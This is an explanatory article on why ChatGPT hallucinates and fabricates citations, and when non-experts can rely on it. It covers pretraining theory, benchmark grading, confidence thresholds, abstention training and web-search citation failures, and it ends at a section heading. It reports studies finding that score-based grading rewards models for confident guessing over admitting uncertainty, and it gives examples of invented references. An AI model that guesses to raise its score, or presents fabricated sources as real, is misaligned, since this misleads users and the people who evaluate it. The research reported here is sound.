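# Hallucination and citation accuracy in ChatGPT: when can non-experts rely on it?

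## What a hallucinated answer is and what a citation promises

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It answers typed questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Many of its replies are correct, but others contain false statements or cite books, studies and court decisions that do not exist, and readers cannot detect these errors from the grammar or tone. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. OpenAI reports that its newer models hallucinate less than its older ones but still do so.

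In an invented example, a woman who takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, asks ChatGPT whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. ChatGPT replies that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, that leaving four hours between the two pills prevents this, and that both findings come from a 2017 trial by Hartwell and Osei, "Dose Timing of Ibuprofen and ACE Inhibitors". The first claim is true. The second is false, because ibuprofen acts on the kidneys in a way that a gap between pills does not undo. The third is also false, because the trial does not exist. All three claims sound equally certain, and the woman has no way to tell them apart.

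The advice about the four-hour gap is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. The reference to the trial is a fabricated citation, one to a source that does not exist. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page for users, lists invented studies and references among hallucinations, so a fabricated citation is one kind of hallucination. If Hartwell and Osei had run a real trial but never varied the timing of the pills, the reference would be an unsupported citation, one to a real source that does not contain what ChatGPT attributes to it. If ChatGPT had answered the question about timing with "I don't know", that would have been an abstention.

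An error rate can measure claims or whole answers. The claim error rate is the share of individual factual claims that are false. The reply makes three claims and two are false, so its claim error rate is two in three. The response error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. By that measure the reply counts as wrong, as it would if only one of thirty claims were false.

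Published figures also depend on how researchers define hallucination, and their definitions differ. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination apart from openly expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. The distinction matters for the woman with the sore back. "I am not sure, but a gap of four hours may help" is no more accurate than the same advice given confidently, but it gives her a reason to ask a pharmacist.

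### How ChatGPT produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the question and what it has written so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" and could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Since several continuations will do, the choice involves some chance, and the same question can get different answers.

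Choosing words by chance is harmless when "around" and "back" are both acceptable, but a birthday has only one right answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article of the same name, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

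The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a large corpus, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to improve them. CSET's *The surprising power of next word prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, also begins its account of language models with this process. OpenAI points out that the corpus has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model picks up facts only as part of learning what text looks like. By OpenAI's account, the finished model also keeps no copies of the documents. What it has learned about one medical trial is spread across its parameters together with what it has learned about thousands of similar trials. It therefore writes a reference from memory the way it writes any other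 text, by putting together likely surnames, a likely title and a likely year. The most likely combination is usually the real one for a famous paper, but for an obscure paper it may not match any paper that exists.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI describes it as the step that brings in human choice and makes the model safer and more usable. Developers often try to reduce hallucinations at this stage, though Kalai and colleagues argue that models score higher on the usual tests by guessing than by admitting they don't know.

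ChatGPT can also search the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, or the user can turn search on. It typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers, and may send more specific ones after the first results come back. Fetching documents for the model to use while it answers is called retrieval. A deep research agent is a mode that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In every case, the model still composes the answer token by token, with the retrieved text added to its input.

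An answer from memory and an answer from retrieved pages can read exactly alike. OpenAI advises users to check the search icon, or look for web sources cited in the reply, to find out whether ChatGPT has searched. When the model writes a reference from memory, it draws only on its parameters. A search citation, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, includes the source's web address, its title, and the points in the answer where the use of that source begins and ends. Such a citation will usually lead to a real page, but the address and title can't show whether the page supports the sentence.

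### The dispute over the word

Each rival name for these errors implies something about what the software is doing. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that the word implies perception, and even consciousness, in a system that shows no evidence of either. They prefer "confabulation", the production of false memories without any intent to deceive. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the American standards agency, also uses "confabulation" in its list of generative AI risks and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software.

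Confabulation is also a symptom in humans. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) says that patients and models behave alike in filling gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. The word also has conflicting technical senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. Its example is a model that, given the same question about a cancer drug, sometimes names the right target and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues reserve the term for errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question they try. They would call the cancer-drug error a "semantic illusion", since the model sometimes gives the right answer.

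Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both medical terms. They take "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for its truth. Soft bullshit requires only that indifference, while hard bullshit requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit and, more controversially, perhaps hard bullshit, if its design amounts to having intentions. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that the argument has implausible implications, and that in education the rhetoric undermines efforts to reduce harm.

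Other critics object to the whole vocabulary. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject saying that these systems "make up" facts or make "mistakes", on the grounds that such wording hides the people who build and deploy them. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue in *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse* (2026) that terms like "hallucination" carry a narrow technical meaning and a looser human one at the same time. "Hallucination" is still the common word, and OpenAI uses it. Whichever word is used, the bullshit argument's most useful point for lay readers still holds. The same process produced the true sentence about ibuprofen and the false one, so a correct first sentence is weak evidence that the second is correct.

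### The four promises of a citation

A citation should let readers check a claim for themselves instead of trusting the writer. For that to work, the source must exist, be available to the reader, say what the answer claims it says, and be current and suited to the question.

A fabricated citation breaks the promise that the cited work exists. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. The university was right, but the title was wrong and the year should have been 2001. DeepSeek and Meta's Llama gave other titles and placed the dissertation at Harvard and MIT, respectively. Any of the three answers would pass in a bibliography, and ChatGPT's would pass most easily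 because checking only the university would seem to confirm it.

A source can exist but be inaccessible to the reader. The woman with the sore back might follow a link to a real article and get an error message, or only an abstract and a $40 paywall. The claim may be sound, but she can't tell a dead link to a real study from a link to an invented one. OpenAI warns that paywalls, technical faults and a website's settings may also keep the model from obtaining a page.

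The promise that the source supports the answer is harder to check, because the link can work and the title can look right even when it doesn't. If ChatGPT had cited a real trial of ibuprofen and blood pressure for the advice about four hours, the woman could have clicked the link, seen both terms in the title and been satisfied. She would have had to read the methods to learn that every patient took the pills together. OpenAI leaves this check to users, telling them to open a cited source and confirm that it supports the answer.

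Last, a source can exist, load and agree with the answer, and still be the wrong one to rely on. It might be a leaflet that a health agency has since replaced, or a trial on healthy volunteers in their twenties when the person asking is seventy and has weak kidneys. It might also be wrong. A comment on Simon Willison's weblog describes answers that correctly summarised online misinformation, and argues that these were not hallucinations, since the model had invented nothing. That distinction helps an engineer, who would fix the search if the source was wrong and the model if it had invented something. The reader ends up with a false belief either way, and when the source is wrong, a working citation appears to confirm it.

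A human author's citation also usually implies that someone has read the source. A fluent reference from ChatGPT gives the same impression, but when the model writes the reference from memory, no one has consulted any source.

### Who the non-expert is, and what checking costs

A non-expert user is someone who cannot judge from their own knowledge whether ChatGPT's answer is right. Examples include the patient in the example above, a student writing about a subject she started studying last week, and a self-represented litigant, who conducts a court case without a lawyer and may file whatever legal authorities ChatGPT supplies.

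Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the question, even if they have a degree in the field. A cardiologist would immediately reject the advice about four hours. But she might still accept the Hartwell and Osei trial as real, because she does not know the tool, nobody knows every trial in cardiology, and references that precise have nearly always been real in her working life. NIST gives another medical example, in which a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. Medical training offers limited protection there, since the error may concern what is in the file, and the doctor can only find it by checking the file.

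The standard advice to all these people is to check ChatGPT's answers. Lisa Adriani, answering a question for Quinnipiac University's library in 2025, tells students to find and read the full text of each citation, and to go back to the original study for scientific or medical claims. This advice is sound, but following it can use up the time ChatGPT was supposed to save. ChatGPT saves time only if the time to ask it and read the reply (*a*) plus the time to check the reply (*c*) is less than the time to do the work oneself (*w*), or *a* + *c* < *w*.

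Suppose the woman would need forty minutes to find a trustworthy answer unaided. Asking ChatGPT takes two minutes, and the reply has three references that take ten minutes each to find and read, so she finishes in thirty-two minutes, eight minutes sooner. If one reference is fabricated and she searches for it for twenty minutes before giving up, the total is forty-two minutes, two more than she would have needed on her own. Fabricated citations can waste a lot of time because a search for something that doesn't exist has no clear stopping point.

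For an expert, *c* is often small, since recognising a wrong answer takes seconds. For a non-expert, it can come close to *w*, because to find out whether a four-hour gap helps, the woman has to do much the same reading she hoped to avoid. A good citation leads straight to a current page that she can open, with a paragraph that answers her question in words she understands. She can then check the answer in two minutes, which makes the tool worth using. If the citation is broken, she has to start over, or skip the check and take the pills four hours apart.

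## Why the model invents facts, and how training can reward saying "I don't know"

A language model trained only on true sentences would normally still invent some facts. OpenAI's 2025 paper on why models hallucinate, the one that tested chatbots on Adam Kalai's birthday and dissertation, proves this and explains why later training leaves many inventions in place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised both the proof and the explanation for the journal *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that the errors arise in pretraining.

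### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The proof compares writing a statement with judging whether a finished one is valid, which is a yes-or-no question. Judging is easier, because a model that writes only true statements has in effect already rejected every false one it might have written. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that judges badly must also make errors when it writes.

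They take all the plausible texts on a subject and divide them into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They assume that the training data contain only valid texts. In the judging test, half the texts are valid ones, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The theorem is then:

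error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Calibration means that confidence matches results. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of real text.

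Suppose that in an invented world of 1,000 people, all text consists of birthday statements and everybody comes up equally often. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. True statements about the 800 pass the threshold, but no statement about the 200 does. The model therefore rejects 200 of the 1,000 true statements, and since true statements make up half the test, its error rate in judging is 10%. Doubling that rate and subtracting |V|/|E| (0.3 points) and δ (zero) gives the theorem's lower bound on the error rate in writing, 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of what the model writes is about the 200 people, and 364 in 365 of those statements are false.

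The general proof treats the two ways of misjudging separately. If the model accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the text's weight in the test. If the model rejects true texts, the proof relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives the texts below the 1/|E| threshold the same total probability as the real distribution does. True texts can account for very little of that total, since there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to false texts.

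Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that actually comes next. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little probability as a group, rescaling their probabilities would lower the penalty, so a well-trained model should have a small δ. OpenAI's paper reprints charts showing that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The proof also applies to models that don't write one word at a time, and to training data with plenty of examples of "I don't know".

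### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model with enough data stops making spelling mistakes. Birthdays don't follow patterns, and OpenAI's article illustrates the problem with pet photographs. A program can learn to sort the photographs into cats and dogs, but no program could learn to sort them by the pets' birthdays.

For facts of this sort, Kalai and colleagues estimate the errors with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, 20 of them from species she has seen only once, Turing's estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a species new to her is 20 in 100. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once (a share called the singleton rate), about a fifth of the birthdays that might come up are probably missing from the data. A calibrated base model (a base model has had only pretraining)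 supplies dates for those people anyway, and nearly all are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

The floor is approximate because the theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the data grow. With 100 million training examples, they lower the floor from 20% to 18%, before any allowance for miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that would keep the error rate in this case to about 20.1%, so nobody could prove a much higher floor. National capitals appear many times in the data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no meaningful floor for them. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

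Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on small models they could fully control. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 entries from the film database IMDb. Each entry listed an actor, a co-star, and a film with its director, genre and year. They changed how often entries repeated to raise the singleton rate from 0% to 100%, and the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration also rose. Small language models trained on made-up biographies also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once.

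The experiment supports the direction of the relationship predicted by the theory better than its exact size. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied with the type of model and the data, and they chose to test the general relationship instead. The journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and employers match those of Kalai and Santosh Vempala, two of the researchers who developed the theory.

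### Why references go wrong

A reference lists surnames, year, title and journal in a fixed order, which a model learns as reliably as spelling. But the details themselves are arbitrary. Nothing about ibuprofen determines that Hartwell rather than Hartley ran a trial of the drug, or that the trial came out in 2017 rather than 2016.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that models invent references for the same reason they invent birthdays, which is that the training data mention the fact only once. They expect a low singleton rate for references because researchers want people to find their work, so a title tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. They suggest instead that the model represents the facts poorly even though the data contain them, and point out that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built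 from the same data.

Counting letters shows how a poor representation causes errors. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

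Kalai's dissertation may be a similar case. Its title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". ChatGPT's wrong title included "Online Algorithms" and "Machine Learning", so it had the right field and part of the right subject. That looks more like an imperfect record of a real document than a pure guess like the three birthdays. But Kalai and colleagues did not count how often the title appears in ChatGPT's training data or measure the singleton rate for references in general, so their explanation remains a conjecture. Their theorem is compatible with it, since the theorem gives a minimum for errors but no maximum. OpenAI's paper adds that models seldom get Einstein's dissertation title wrong, presumably because so many texts mention it.

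### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

According to OpenAI's paper, post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models copy from false statements in their data. It has been less successful at stopping models from answering when they have no answer. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the letters.

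Older models did the same. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete a list that began "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", a person who does not exist. No model in the Pythia family abstained on such questions. Those with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers and often repeated themselves, while larger ones invented over 30%. On questions that did have answers, models with instruction training, a form of post-training, generally repeated themselves less and hallucinated more than their base versions. Starting a numbered list of 25 titles makes abstaining unusually hard, but models continued to hallucinate even when shown examples of abstention. The stronger models were worse for readers in one respect, because someone who doesn't know manga can spot a repeated line but not an invented title.

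Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. A model that answers "10 September" to every question about an unknown birthday will be right about once in 365 questions, while a model that admits ignorance will score zero. However unsure the model is, guessing is the better choice as long as some answer has a chance of being right. Developers use these scores to choose between training data, algorithms and finished models, so Kalai and colleagues argue that they keep favoring guessing.

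"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave "I don't know" no credit. These included GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations. The sample is small and was chosen to cover the tests that get the most attention. Other tests reward abstention, including one on social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but their results are rarely among the headline scores.

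Accuracy scores can hide how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would place o4-mini higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

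### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The question comes with a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a chance *c* of being right, the average score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

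which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. A model that wants the best score should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, and abstain when it does not.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
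| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the *Nature* version uses. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score at 67% confidence, below the 75% threshold.

A model with a 60% chance of being right about the four-hour gap between ibuprofen and lisinopril should give the advice under ordinary grading and under the 0.5 threshold, and abstain under the two higher thresholds. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which differs between a drug question and a pub quiz, so Kalai and colleagues want the test to state it. If the penalty is hidden, the best-scoring model is the one whose level of caution happens to match the examiner's.

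The American SAT once penalised wrong answers, as have some Indian entrance exams, and researchers have long done the same in specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues add a stated threshold and call for mainstream benchmarks to adopt it, since a separate test for honesty has little influence while all the others reward guessing.

### Signs that a model can tell when it is guessing

A threshold helps only if something in the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. OpenAI's paper cites earlier work in which questioning a model and measuring its internal activity both helped predict whether its answers were right. Miao and Kearns describe work by Agrawal and colleagues, who found that follow-up questions can expose inconsistencies in a fabricated citation. A model has no stored record of a paper it invented, so its later answers about that paper may contradict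 each other. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which was a similar warning, but a user who asked only once would have missed it.

Kalai and colleagues turned this into a simple check and tried it on SimpleQA with four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered every question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions. The percentages for wrong answers are calculated from published scores and may be off by a point.

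| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and a seventh of the right ones. It used no outside information, so the model's own answers must have contained usable evidence of which ones were guesses. The check cannot catch an error that the model makes the same way twice. Kim and colleagues call this persistent kind of error confabulation. GPT-5 was still wrong on 14% of the questions.

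Telling the models the scoring rule also helped. When the question included the rule for a threshold of 0.5, which deducts one point for each error, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 5 to 18 per hundred questions. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At 0.75 and 0.9, they all scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A user who adds "only answer if you are 90% sure" to a question can therefore expect somewhat more caution from models like these, but not 90% accuracy.

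A model could also state its confidence and leave the decision to the reader. But calibration alone does not make answers true. A model that was always wrong and attached "0% confident" to each answer would be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues think it may often be better to withhold such answers, particularly from people who ignore warnings of low confidence.

### Training a model to abstain

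Developers can build the same penalty into training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts questions with known answers, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, which encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a version that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help, which sets the threshold at 50%, and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at 99%. With λ = 0, the model answers everything again. The method changes only the reward, not the model's architecture.

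*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea, with an adjustable reward for abstaining. Across several models and datasets, changing that reward directly controlled how much accuracy the model traded for fewer hallucinations. This fits the comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had nearly the same accuracy but abstention rates 51 points apart. A developer can set how often a model guesses, at least on short questions with one right answer. This is harder for an essay with thirty claims and ten references, because a program cannot easily check it and the useful response is usually to leave out the doubtful parts rather than refuse the whole task.

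Miao and Kearns tried to reduce hallucination by changing the training data instead. If calibration forces a model to err, making it overconfident about some facts it has seen should help. They repeated 5% of the training biographies ten times in the last stage of training. In a small model called T5-Small, hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept rising slowly without the repetition.

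The 40% figure should not be applied to ChatGPT. In two versions of GPT-2, an early relative of ChatGPT's models, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. The method also works by steering the model towards the repeated facts, which might then appear when nobody asked for them. Adding missing facts through further training is not a simple solution either. OpenAI's paper cites work in which training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

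### Is some hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no amount of progress can remove hallucinations. Their first proof lists all possible language models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A second proof uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. If a model answered this question for every program and was wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce the algorithm Turing ruled out. A model that always answers must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

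The printed proof of the first argument's stronger version, that every model fails on infinitely many questions, contains a slip. It assigns question *k* to model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which always equals *k*, so each model still gets only one question. A different assignment would fix this. The more serious problem is that these proofs concern models that have to answer. In the halting proof, the model can only output yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues write that refusing such a question would reveal incompleteness, which is a much smaller fault than stating a falsehood.

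OpenAI's paper argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. It gives the example of a program that has a calculator and a list of stored questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but by the paper's theorem it cannot be calibrated in the way a base model is. In a talk on the paper, the speaker said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

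The reply shows that hallucination is not inevitable, but a calculator with a list of answers can do little of what people use a chatbot for. The same paper cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The calculator example therefore does not settle whether ChatGPT could stop hallucinating and still answer most of what people ask, which is the more important question for non-experts.

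### What abstaining costs

A chatbot that answers "I don't know" too often is useless, and a company may fear that its users will leave for one that always has an answer. The consistency check gives an estimate of what is lost: with it, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers per hundred questions, but also 30 fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to do slightly over half as much harm. Most people with a medical or legal question would accept either trade. However, SimpleQA consists of hard questions, and the check would be less worthwhile on everyday ones, where there are fewer errors to remove. It also adds expense and delay to every question, because the model has to answer twice and then compare the answers.

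For the woman with the sore back, "I don't know" would have wasted far less time than a search for a trial that does not exist. ChatGPT could also have abstained without refusing to answer, by telling her that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril and leaving out the four-hour gap and the reference. OpenAI's paper mentions hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. It also contrasts an overconfident "September 30", given in reply to a question about a date, with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn". The paper acknowledges that its three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out such answers.

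New benchmarks are less certain to change what ChatGPT does. People rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without one are closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. Someone has to choose how cautious the model should be by default, and OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. It does not settle how many right answers are worth giving up to avoid one wrong answer.

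Kalai and Nachum, who work for OpenAI, place much of the responsibility for hallucination on leaderboards that the whole field shares. Yet OpenAI didn't wait for the leaderboards to change before releasing gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA than its predecessor but made far fewer errors. Anthropic has reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Both cases suggest that developers can already train models to make fewer confident errors and publish the results. Better benchmarks would mainly reduce the commercial cost of doing so.

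Web search gives the model facts that its parameters lack, and OpenAI's paper cites several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But the argument about grading applies to any language model, with or without search. When a search finds nothing useful, training on right-or-wrong scores still encourages the model to guess from memory.

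## How ChatGPT finds and cites sources, and where each step fails

To answer a question using web search, the model has to decide to search, write a query, choose pages, read them, write a claim and attach the right reference, and each step can go wrong. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of the earlier model GPT-3 that searched the web, opened pages and collected references from them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, point out that WebGPT could not invent a web address, because it cited only pages it had visited. Its developers warned, though, that it had learned to use sources as evidence but not how to judge their reliability. GopherCite, a 2022 system from DeepMind, backed its answers with word-for-word quotations, and on one set of questions 80% of its answers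 were both plausible and supported.

Commercial products may be less strict, since they can also write a web address from memory. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four early search engines that answered in prose with citations, which were Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, yet raters scored the answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average. The audit came before OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in 2024 and deep research in 2025.

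### Deciding to search and writing the query

If ChatGPT doesn't search the web, it can only cite from what it learned in training. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* examined about 14,000 real conversations with search-enabled chatbots from spring 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o fetched nothing from the web for 24% of its answers, and Google's Gemini for 34%. Readers can recognize such answers by their missing or broken web links.

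Skipping the search can be harmless when the subject is well known. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash web search and the titles and first authors of 931 scientific papers. The models had to return each reference in BibTeX, a format that lists details such as authors, year, journal and page numbers. GPT-5 did not search for 49 of the papers, 48 of them highly cited. It still got 85% of the details right for those 49, compared with 81% across all 931.

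For papers from 2025 and 2026, the three models searched more than 97% of the time but got only 65% of the details right, compared with 93% for highly cited papers. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The quality of the search results probably matters too. On papers about AI, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 60% for 2025 papers to 35% for 2026 papers. Its training data ended before either year, so memory can't explain the drop, but search engines had probably indexed fewer of the newest papers.

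A query can also repeat a mistaken assumption in the user's question. Suppose the woman with the sore back asks how long to wait between lisinopril and ibuprofen, and ChatGPT searches for "time between ibuprofen and lisinopril". The results may all be pages about spacing out pills, with no warning that spacing doesn't help with these two drugs. The error is hard to see because the sources seem to match her question. A query about whether the two drugs are safe together would have been more useful.

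### Choosing and reading the pages

A page can be on the right subject and still be a poor source. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on difficult requests from its users. Experts wrote the marking schemes, which include points for citing primary documents. OpenAI's deep research agent, running on the o3 model, scored 45.8 out of 100 on citation quality. Perplexity's own agent came first with 64.6. A low score does not mean that the citations are false, because a report can lose points for citing an accurate news story about a company's accounts instead of the accounts themselves.

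GPT-5.1's searches showed a similar weakness. When Rao and colleagues asked it to cite academic sources, about 18% of the links they collected from it went to Reddit, a discussion site, compared with under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Good sources can be harder to open. When Rao and colleagues used a program to check the addresses, websites denied it access to 7% to 17% of them, depending on the model, and most of the refusals came from academic publishers. A chatbot blocked in the same way may have only an abstract or a search excerpt to work from, so its answer may describe the study's main finding correctly but get the dose, the sample or the exceptions wrong.

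When a system does get the text, it reads one document far more reliably than several at once. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through three open-source deep research systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which each divide the work among components that search, take notes and write the final report. Components that summarised or excerpted a single document made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of the samples. In AI-Q, summaries that combined all the documents from one search had mistakes in 62% of sentences.

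### Writing the claim and attaching the reference

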